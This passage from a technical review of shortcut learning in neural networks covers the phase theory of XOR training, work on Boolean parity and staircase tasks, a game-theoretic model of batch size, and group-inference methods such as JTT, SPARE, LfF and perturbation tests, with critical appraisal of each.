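$$\eta\, a\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda\right).$$

This pushes the shortcut weight towards the same sign as the output weight $a$. Shortcut weights that start with the wrong sign soon cross zero, because they start small. A random weight vector of length $\theta$ has a component of about $\theta/\sqrt{d}$ on any one input, and each step changes the shortcut weight by an amount on the order of $\eta\theta$. In the main simulation, with $d = 100$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\theta = 0.01$, a typical starting weight is 0.001 and a step is 0.0002, so crossing zero takes about five steps.

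In phase Ib the signs agree, so a larger shortcut weight increases the output weight, which makes the next step in the shortcut weight larger. The shortcut therefore grows exponentially. The signal part also grows by a roughly constant factor per step, but it starts out behind the shortcut. Its gradient comes only from inputs where the signal part determines whether the neuron is active, and such inputs are rare while the signal weights are small. After about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network predicts from $x_3$ on almost every input. The signal part is then much smaller than the shortcut, but the shortcut has not suppressed it.

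Suppression comes in phase II, which takes up most of training. Majority examples now have a margin of about $+\gamma$ and counterexamples about $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an average of the squared shortcut weights. Write $\psi(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. A majority example then pulls with strength $1-\psi(\gamma)$ and a counterexample pulls the other way with strength $\psi(\gamma)$. The net push on the shortcut weight is proportional to

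$$(1-\lambda)\,(1-\psi(\gamma)) - \lambda\,\psi(\gamma) = 1-\lambda-\psi(\gamma).$$

The shortcut therefore keeps growing, ever more slowly, as long as $\psi(\gamma)$ is below $1-\lambda$. Meanwhile the signal part almost stops growing, because the majority examples contribute little gradient to any weight. The same happens in gradient starvation, but the proof here covers a network whose internal features change during training. The shortcut weight has also become so large that it usually determines whether a neuron is active, regardless of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

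### What the theorem covers

The theorem is that after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger, the network's accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the counterexamples, where $C$ is a constant. The probability of this approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no shortcut.

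The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. Only phase II needs this condition, and the analysis of phases Ia and Ib also holds when $\lambda$ is constant. By the end of phase II, $\gamma$ has reached about $\log\log d$, where $1-\psi(\gamma)$ is about $1/\log d$. If $\lambda$ were larger than that, the push on the shortcut would turn negative before the phase ended.

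The comparison with learning XOR alone is inexact. With larger starting weights, training in the theorem stops earlier than in Glasgow's result by a factor of $\log\log d$. With smaller weights, the number of steps matches, but LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that small starting weights slow down the learning of XOR. In both cases, the theorem describes the network at a single moment and does not cover further training.

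The main simulation showed all three phases with only ten neurons and batches of 5,000 fresh examples. At $d = 100$, the theorem's assumptions require well over $\log^5 d \approx 2{,}000$ neurons and, taken literally, batches of billions of examples. The phases therefore seem to occur more widely than the proof guarantees, at least for this kind of data. The proof also depends on the inputs being +1 or −1, and it covers only two-layer networks and data with one core feature and one shortcut.

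### A correlation of fixed strength

If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the push on the shortcut reaches zero at a margin of

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The shortcut weight can overshoot this point and then shrink, which weakens its hold on the signal. In simulations with larger $\lambda$, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The number of neurons devoted to XOR increased with $\lambda$.

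There is no theorem for this case. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead analyse an idealised single neuron whose output weight always equals its shortcut weight in size. Once the shortcut has settled at $\gamma^*$, the signal grows exponentially at the rate $R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If its starting size is $s_0$, it overtakes the shortcut after a time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{R}.$$

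Dividing this by the learning rate gives the number of steps. The table uses the simulation's learning rate of 0.05 and a starting size of 0.001.

| Share of counterexamples ($\lambda$) | $\gamma^*$ | Growth rate $R$ | Steps until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.09 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

In this model the core feature always dominates eventually, but this takes a very long time when counterexamples are rare. This suggests that the main theorem, which covers only a limited stretch of training, describes a delay. However, the formula is unreliable for weak shortcuts. $R$ is largest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.18 and falls to zero at ½, which would imply that a useless shortcut can stop the network from learning XOR. This prediction comes from tying the output weight to the shortcut weight, and it disagrees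 with the simulations.

### Simpler shortcuts, longer delays

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found many of these patterns in experiments in *Complexity Matters*. They write $\lambda$ for the probability that the shortcut agrees with the label, the reverse of the convention above, so this report gives their settings as agreement rates. Their core feature and shortcut are Boolean functions of separate sets of inputs. One family of these functions is parity, where a feature of degree $k$ is the product of $k$ inputs. In these terms, the XOR problem has a core feature of degree 2 and a shortcut of degree 1.

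Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on batches of 64 fresh examples. They measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The delay changed little as the agreement rate rose to about 80%, then increased sharply. Even at 99% agreement, networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When training examples were limited, the delay became a lasting loss of accuracy.

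Part of the delay in learning the core feature appears in the first gradient. For a shortcut of degree $s$ and a core feature of degree $c$ among $n$ inputs, the shortcut's initial advantage scales roughly as $n^{(c-s)/2}$ times its correlation with the label, so a gap of a few degrees gives the shortcut a very large lead.

The rest comes after the network has learned the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues show that the best predictor using only the shortcut has a margin equal to the log-odds that the shortcut is right, which is the $\gamma^*$ of the XOR model. With $\lambda$ again standing for the share of counterexamples, each majority example now pulls with strength $\lambda$ and each counterexample with strength $1-\lambda$. The total pull towards the core feature is

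$$(1-\lambda)\,\lambda + \lambda\,(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a shortcut, the core feature's gradient would be ½. Learning the shortcut reduces it to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times that size, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. This is 36% at 90% agreement, 19% at 95% and 4% at 99%. The counterexamples contribute half of the remaining gradient, even when they are only one example in a hundred.

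This fraction changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so it cannot explain why the delay rose suddenly above 80%. Qiu and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds that of the core feature only when the correlation is strong enough, and gradient descent is less able to undo what the shortcut neurons have learned when agreement rates are high.

### When the phases overlap

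In the parity experiments, the network first came to follow the shortcut almost completely and learned the core feature only later. Qiu and colleagues found no such clean order with staircase functions, which take the sign of a sum like

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

Each term in a staircase function makes the next one easier to learn. With a shortcut staircase of degree 7, a core staircase of degree 14 and 90% agreement, the network learned both at the same time. The first term of the core staircase is a single input, so gradient descent can start on it as early as on the shortcut. Methods that use the network's early mistakes to find counterexamples can fail here, because they depend on a period when the network has learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases resemble real data more closely than parities do, because their learning curves look more like those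 of real datasets.

Pretraining can change the order as well. Qiu and colleagues used linear probes on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, and found that networks pretrained on a large image collection often encoded the core feature well from the outset. Such a network may still use the shortcut first, so the order in which a network encodes features can differ from the order in which they start to affect its predictions.

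### Separate neurons and a lasting shortcut

In both Boolean tasks, the neurons split into two groups. Nearly all the neurons that had learned the shortcut stayed with it, while others gradually built up weights on the core inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations with constant $\lambda$. Li and colleagues looked for it in an image classifier trained on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. They fitted one linear probe for the digit class and one for the colour, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons, the digit probe used three and the colour probe used a different one. This fits with separate subnetworks, but the penalty favours using a few neurons even if many others carry the same information.

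The split arises in ReLU networks because core inputs cannot switch a neuron on or off if its shortcut weights outweigh all its core weights combined. Qiu and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the gradient on the neuron's core weights is then zero, so it cannot later become a core neuron. It also takes up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

At high agreement rates, learning the core feature did not erase the shortcut. A linear probe could still recover the shortcut after long training, and the shortcut neurons kept their weights even with regularisation. At an agreement rate of about 60%, the shortcut faded as the model came to rely on the core feature.

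The loss function explains much of this. Let the core subnetwork contribute $c$ to every example's margin, and let the shortcut subnetwork add $s$ on majority examples and subtract $s$ on counterexamples. The average loss is

$$-(1-\lambda)\log\psi(c+s) - \lambda\log\psi(c-s).$$

At 90% agreement, the best value of $s$ is 2.2 before the network has learned anything about the core feature, and still about 1.1 when $c = 5$. Qiu and colleagues write that this value goes to zero as $c$ grows without limit, but minimising their loss over $s$ gives a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, half the original value. Removing a strong shortcut completely therefore never minimises the cross-entropy. At 60% agreement, the corresponding values are only 0.4 and 0.2.

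The retained shortcut need not cause errors. With $c = 5$ and $s = 1.1$, a majority example has a margin of 6.1 and a counterexample 3.9, so the network classifies both correctly. Changing the shortcut would alter the network's confidence but not its prediction. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can reduce the shortcut's contribution further by shrinking the output weights of the shortcut neurons.

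### Training as a game

Li and colleagues propose that batch size determines which feature a model relies on in the long run. In their theory, gradient descent favours shortcuts when it uses the full training set and core features when it uses small batches.

Li and colleagues agree that networks usually learn the shortcut first. In their Colored-MNIST task, digits are labelled by whether they are below 5, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images. The network learned colour early and the digit later. They attribute this to networks first learning the directions in which the data vary most. The difference between the colours accounts for 25.4% of the variance in the images, compared with 16.6% for the difference between the two digit classes.

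The analysis then uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Each training example is a player. Its strategy is to pull the weights mainly towards either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. In each round, the strategy with the higher payoff gains one player, and every player also has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of switching at random.

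Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that play core, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have already had. A constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 describes the interference between them. With full batches, the payoffs are

$$\pi_{\text{core}} = (1+\kappa w_2 - w_1)\,[\alpha - \kappa(1-\alpha)],$$
$$\pi_{\text{shortcut}} = (1-w_2-\kappa w_1)\,[\kappa\alpha + (1-\alpha)].$$

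A strategy's payoff rises as more examples use it, because they all train the same subnetwork. The all-shortcut and all-core populations can therefore both sustain themselves, with a tipping point between them. For $\kappa = 0.2$, $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, this point is at $\alpha = 55\%$, so about 55% of the players must switch at random to tip an all-shortcut population, compared with about 45% for an all-core one. When random switches are very rare, the population spends almost all its time in the state that is harder to leave, here all-shortcut. This result is the full-batch theorem, and it holds even though a player has a higher payoff in the all-core population (0.94) than in the all-shortcut one (0.78).

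With small batches, a player's payoff depends on who else is in its batch. Suppose a few core players appear in an all-shortcut population and happen to fill one batch. They earn 0.94 while everyone else earns 0.78, so the core strategy starts to spread. By the mini-batch theorem, a large enough population ends up playing core.

### How far the game resembles training

The full-batch result holds only if the shortcut is not too far ahead. A subnetwork that has already had much training yields smaller payoffs, so a large lead puts the shortcut at a disadvantage in this model. With $\kappa = 0.2$, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the tipping point falls to 42% and the all-core population becomes the stable one. The theorem's statement fails to exclude this case because it limits $w_1 - w_2$, whereas the proof limits $w_2 - w_1$. Only the proof's condition gives the claimed result.

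The mini-batch result has a different weakness. If every batch contains at least one player of each kind, the mini-batch payoffs equal the full-batch payoffs, so small batches help only when all the players in a batch use the same strategy. Core players can take over from almost nothing only if enough of them land in the same batch by chance. With 128 examples per batch and tens of thousands in the training set, this would practically never happen in a real training run. The theorem still holds because training time goes to infinity before $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

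The game also rests on strong assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the two subnetworks already exist and share no neurons, and that the two strategies have equal strength and keep a constant angle to the update. More fundamentally, they assume that examples switch to the more successful strategy. In real gradient descent, the current weights and an example's own loss determine that example's pull, and they do not derive the switching rule from these. They also acknowledge that their batches divide up a weighted "effective" number of examples, which only approximates real mini-batches.

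There is some evidence that training with smaller batches reduces shortcut learning. On Colored-MNIST with a little added noise, full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, but the examples' gradients grouped by colour after full-batch training and by digit after mini-batch training. In a separate comparison, measured shortcut bias fell as the batches became smaller. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches, but this is weak evidence about shortcuts because colour still predicted the label in the test set. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, so a controlled comparison would need to hold the number of updates and the learning rate fixed.

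### Can the two theories both be right?

Three differences in setup may explain why the XOR network followed the shortcut despite being trained on mini-batches, contrary to what the game model would suggest. LaBonte and Muthukumar need batches so large that each batch's gradient stays very close to the average over all possible examples, so their training resembles full-batch descent on an unlimited dataset more than ordinary small-batch training. Their theorem also covers only a limited number of steps, while that of Li and colleagues describes an infinite run. Finally, under the strong correlation in the XOR theorem, no core subnetwork forms within that time, whereas the game model assumes one exists.

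The simulations with constant $\lambda$ are harder to explain with the game model. They used batches of 5,000, which leave little random variation between updates, yet the network still learned XOR. Small-batch noise therefore does not seem necessary for learning the core feature when each batch contains new examples. It could matter more on a fixed dataset, where a network can memorise the counterexamples and then has little loss left to push it towards the core feature. A direct test would train the XOR network on a fixed dataset with several batch sizes and the same number of updates. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that their proof does not extend to reused data or to batches of a single example.

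## Can learning speed reveal a shortcut?

If a network learns the shortcut first, it gets the counterexamples wrong early in training and fits them only later. In principle, researchers can therefore find counterexamples without group labels by recording which examples the network learns slowly. Several methods use losses, predictions or internal representations from training to do this. Most aim to give the counterexamples more weight in a second round of training, which is a narrower goal than identifying the shortcut. For example, researchers could list the bird photographs that a network learns slowly without knowing that the background caused the difficulty.

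### Early losses and early mistakes

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. The loss on the matching images soon fell to near zero. The loss on the other 1% rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the matching images was near zero. The network scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on such images scored 96.4%. When colour was the label and the digit was the correlated cue, accuracy was almost 100% and the two loss curves were nearly indistinguishable. The gap between the curves therefore seems to appear only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

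Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks side by side. The first should follow the shortcut as closely as possible, so it minimises a generalised cross-entropy,

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is $p^q$ times that of ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%, so training concentrates on examples that the network already classifies well. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy but weights each example by

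$$W = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks. A counterexample with losses of 2 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and a majority example with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the paired networks with a simpler procedure, JTT:

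1. Train an ordinary ERM model for $T$ epochs (passes through the data), stopping before it memorises the counterexamples.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Train a new model on a dataset that repeats each example in the error set many times.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, reached 91.4% and 88.9% respectively. It minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image.

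On Waterbirds, the error set included many images that fit the shortcut as well as counterexamples to it. It contained 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported rates for the other groups imply that more than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned these images slowly because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain comes from correcting an imbalance between the classes. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.0%.

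### Clustering the first outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason to look for groups in the first epochs. They write each input as $x = v_c + v_s + \xi$, the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature and random noise, with the two features at right angles. A wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Yang and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps its responses to the core feature and to the shortcut are approximately proportional to

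$$t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with shortcut value $s$, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class, $c'$, with the same shortcut value.

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 475 of the 500 waterbirds are on water, and so are 25 landbirds. Up to a common factor and some noise, the early output is $0.5\lVert v_c\rVert^2 + 0.45\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ for a waterbird on water and $0.5\lVert v_c\rVert^2 - 0.45\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ for a waterbird on land. The core term is the same for both, so the gap of $0.9\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ comes only from the background. If this gap is large compared with the noise, the outputs separate nearly all majority examples from nearly all counterexamples.

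A second theorem applies once the approximate linear model has converged. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the noise in the shortcut and core features, each divided by that feature's size. On majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output, on a scale where the labels are ±1. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, this limit is about 0.14. The theorem holds when the classes are balanced and the minority's share of the data approaches zero.

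Both theorems also require more training examples than input dimensions. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, but a colour photograph of the usual 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. The experiments on photographs also used a deep convolutional network, so the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will work on photographs.

SPARE (for "separate early and resample") trains a network for one or two epochs on most benchmarks, then clusters the outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. Training then continues on a resampled dataset, in which each example is weighted by $(1/m)^\lambda$, where $m$ is the size of its cluster. With $\lambda = 1$, every cluster in a class supplies equally many draws. With $\lambda = 2$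 and clusters of 475 and 25 images, the smaller cluster would supply 95% of the draws. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 when the silhouette score was at least 0.9, and to 2 or 3 otherwise.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
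| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |

In UrbanCars, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, both usually match the type of car, so a model can use either as a shortcut. Methods that correct for one shortcut can increase reliance on the other. When both the background and the object matched the wrong type of car, accuracy fell by about 9 points with SPARE and 40 with JTT.

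These scores measure the whole procedure, including retraining. When Yang and colleagues applied JTT's upsampling to SPARE's groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, so better groups account for about 3 points of SPARE's advantage over JTT and better sampling for about 5. The 3-point difference is smaller than the variation between JTT runs.

### Prediction depth

A network's layers offer another measure of how easy an example is. To find an example's prediction depth, researchers build a nearest-neighbour classifier at every layer, which labels the example by the training examples whose representations are most similar. The depth is the first layer from which the answer no longer changes:

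$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f^{k}(x) = f^{i}(x)\ \text{for all}\ i > k\},$$

where $f^k$ is the classifier at layer $k$. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that early layers learn easy features and that networks learn easy features first. A cluster of examples at low depth early in training should therefore be a warning of a harmful shortcut. In their experiments, it appeared within two epochs.

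Murali and colleagues tested this idea on stacked pairs of images, one holding the core feature and the other a shortcut that always matched the label. The core feature was an item of clothing (average depth 3.9). The shortcut was either a handwritten digit, which was easier (2.2), or a photograph of a vehicle, which was harder (6.8). When they blanked out the shortcut, accuracy fell to 50.8%, about chance, for the network trained with the digit, but stayed at 99.0% for the one trained with the vehicle. They call a shortcut harmful only if breaking its link with the label makes the label harder to predict. Whether a feature is harmful therefore depends on the model, as in the star-and-moon task.

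This definition requires intervening on the shortcut, which is possible only once someone suspects it. The depth plot needs a similar comparison, because low depth alone could mean either an easy task or a difficult one with an easy shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits, for example, have an average depth of 2.2 with no shortcut present. Murali and colleagues suggest following up an early peak with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction.

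In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) use prediction depth to locate shortcuts within networks that analyse medical images. They combine it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to identify the layers where the shortcut's learned features appear. Across several shortcuts, architectures and datasets, they report a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which it appears and how much the model relies on it. Depth may therefore indicate how much a model relies on a shortcut, but it does not identify the feature involved.

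### Mutual information

A network that needs only a white patch to classify an image can discard almost everything else in it. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, therefore track $I(X;Z)$, the information a network's representation $Z$ carries about its input $X$. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, with a white patch in one corner of every even digit. $I(X;Z)$ rose at first and then dropped sharply. At that point the loss on clean test images began to rise, which suggests that the drop occurred when the network switched to relying on the patch.

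The signal was weaker for imperfect shortcuts. When only some of the even digits had a patch, the information settled at a lower level than without the shortcut but did not drop much during training. The pattern was similar on CelebA portraits in which all the men had black hair and all the women blond. Detecting a lower level requires a run on comparable data without the shortcut. A simple core feature would presumably allow the same compression, but Adnan and colleagues did not test this.

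Mutual information is also very hard to compute for images, so they used an upper bound that can be computed for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. Murali and colleagues object that this rules out ordinary architectures, while prediction depth works on any layered network.

### Other reasons for slow learning

Networks are also slow to learn wrong labels, and Nam and colleagues point out that the loss on counterexamples behaves much like the loss on randomly labelled examples. If 2% of the labels in the 1,000 photographs were wrong, an early model that classifies by background alone would misclassify about 49 correctly labelled counterexamples and 19 mislabelled majority images. With only five counterexamples, the mislabelled images would outnumber them about four to one, and upweighting the errors would mostly teach the second model wrong labels.

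A rare kind of waterbird, or one half hidden by reeds, may also take longer to learn whatever the background. The many waterbirds on water in JTT's error set are an observed example. On CelebA, the rates from Liu and colleagues imply that roughly three-quarters of the error set were blond women, also a majority group. Yang and colleagues likewise found that JTT's groups on CelebA followed hair colour more closely than gender, while SPARE's followed gender.

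A complex shortcut causes the opposite problem, because it may not produce distinctive early mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and SPARE on their Boolean tasks, using the Jaccard score, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, to compare the inferred minority $A$ with the true minority $B$. A perfect match scores 1. Both methods found the minority on parity data. But the score stayed below 0.5 on staircase data, where the learning phases overlap, and on stacked images with a harder shortcut. In both cases, upsampling the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy.

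The lack of improvement is stronger evidence of failure than a low Jaccard score. JTT's error set on Waterbirds has a Jaccard score of only about 0.3 by the counts above, yet JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points.

### Choosing when to stop

JTT and LfF use no group labels for the training images, but they depend heavily on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. All four lower figures are worse than those of an ordinary model tuned with group labels. Average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker penalties on the weights, which let a model memorise the examples that the methods are meant to identify.

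On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range. With 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the usual number, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but it fell to 76.0% with half that many. Even a small validation set requires someone to know which groups to label.

SPARE needs to search far fewer epochs, since its theory points to the first few. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still chose the epoch by how well the clusters matched the labelled validation groups. They clustered the model's final outputs on three datasets and the preceding layer's outputs on CelebA, because these choices gave the best worst-group accuracy. For Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, they had no group labels and tried epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. According to their appendix, they chose between these by the final model's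 average test accuracy, so they used the test set for tuning.

### Perturbing a finished model

Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026) avoids the choice of epoch by testing the network after training has finished. Kumar argues that a converged network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises counterexamples one at a time, so its predictions on counterexamples should be more fragile. The test blurs each training image and records whether the predicted class changes. It needs two predictions per image, with and without the blur, and no threshold.

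Kumar applied this to an ImageNet-pretrained network trained on Waterbirds. The table compares JTT's error set with the images whose predictions changed. The counts for JTT's error set are estimates from the published rates. The two studies used separately trained models, so the comparison is not controlled.

| Group | Training images | JTT error set | Changed by blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | about 4 | 256 |
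| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | about 68 | 130 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | about 49 | 39 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | about 136 | 37 |

The blur test found 70.4% of the counterexamples, but only 36.6% of the images it flagged were counterexamples. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained from the same starting weights, drawing equally from all four sets. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. Two controls with the same architecture, optimiser and number of epochs reached 57.3% with ordinary training and 85.8% with the true groups.

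Kumar regards the false positives as mostly harmless, but they seem to have limited the gain for landbirds on water. Resampling raised this group from 3.8% of the draws to only about 9%, because it shared its quarter of the draws with 256 flagged landbirds on land. Only 76 waterbirds were flagged, so waterbirds on land rose from 1.2% to about 13%. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when Kumar used the true groups.

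The resampling also balances the two classes, and Kumar did not include a control that only balanced them. Class balancing probably does not explain the result, though, because it raised Waterbirds worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points when Yang and colleagues tested it alone.

The flips also have a simpler explanation than fragile memories. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but preserves colour and coarse structure. On Waterbirds, it probably obscures the bird more than the background. A model that uses both cues would then rely more on the background, which would change its answers mainly on counterexamples, whether or not it had memorised them. If the shortcut were a small detail, such as the metal token on a hospital X-ray, the same blur could erase it and change the model's predictions on majority examples instead.

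A perturbation that damages the background but leaves the bird intact would help separate these explanations. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed, did not vary the size of the blur, and made no matched comparison with other detection methods. Preliminary experiments suggested the signal is weaker before convergence, but Kumar reports no systematic results for earlier checkpoints.

### From a group of images to a shortcut

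SPARE's run on Restricted ImageNet comes closest to discovering an unknown shortcut. Yang and colleagues looked for clusters with many images misclassified as another class and found that the network mistook many frogs for insects. They inspected the insect clusters from epoch 8 and saw that one was full of green leaves. Grad-CAM also highlighted the leaves, and still did at the end of training. They labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect of retraining with SPARE, which raised accuracy on the minority of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%.

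SPARE's clusters alone do not show that a class contains a shortcut. SPARE chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is defined only for two or more clusters, so it splits every class whether or not a shortcut is present. On Restricted ImageNet, it divided the cats into 3,236 images that the network already classified perfectly and 3,264 that it classified with 9% accuracy. The two groups could differ in whether they contain a shortcut, or the second could just be harder to classify.

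The theorem on early outputs does not distinguish shortcuts from valid features either, because it depends only on a feature's size and its correlation with the label. A valid feature that most members of a class share, such as webbed feet among waterbirds, could produce the same split. Yang and colleagues could call the leaves a shortcut because they already knew that leaves do not define an insect.

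## Does the size of weight drift indicate shortcut use?

Most of the methods above need a record of the training run, but measuring the size of the weight drift requires only the weights from before and after training. If the drift were consistently larger or smaller in networks that rely on shortcuts than in other networks, developers could check for shortcuts without using group labels or running the model on any images.

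### Measuring the distance

The absolute distance from initialisation is the length of the drift vector:

$$r = \lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert$$

The relative distance divides $r$ by $\lVert\theta_0\rVert$, the length of the starting weight vector. Either distance can also be computed layer by layer, which helps because changes in a large layer can mask changes in a small one. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the movement of each weight by the standard deviation of the layer's starting weights and averages the result over the layer. A score of 1 means the weights have moved by one standard deviation on average.

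The weight norm $\lVert\theta_T\rVert$ is related to the distance by

$$\lVert\theta_T\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_0\rVert^2 + r^2 + 2\,\theta_0^\top(\theta_T-\theta_0).$$

Evidence about the norm of a network's weights can't be treated as evidence about how far the weights have moved. Suppose two networks start with weight vectors of length 10 and each moves a distance of 5. One moves straight towards zero, so its norm falls to 5, while the other moves at right angles to its starting vector, so its norm rises to about 11.2.

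The word "drift" also has other meanings in this literature. Shvetsov and colleagues mostly use it for a shift of the average weight below zero. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) uses it for an effect of taking large gradient steps instead of infinitely small ones.

### Distance and generalisation

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, used the distance to study why very large networks do not generalise worse than small ones. They trained networks with four hidden layers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the width (the number of units per layer). The distance stayed roughly constant or fell as the width grew, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. It increased with the share of wrong labels and with the number of training examples $m$, typically at a rate between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$.

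The norm behaves differently because it includes the starting weights. A layer that connects $H$ units to $H$ others has $H^2$ weights, each with a starting variance of about $1/H$, so its initial norm is about $\sqrt{H}$. Quadrupling the width doubles the norm before training begins. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that an untrained network has a small gap between training and test error at any width, although a common complexity measure based on its norm grows with width. The relative distance has the opposite problem, because it halves if the distance stays constant while the initial norm doubles, whatever the network has learned.

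They also prove that restricting the distance limits a linear network's capacity to fit random labels, regardless of its width. They leave open whether the distance can explain generalisation in ordinary networks.

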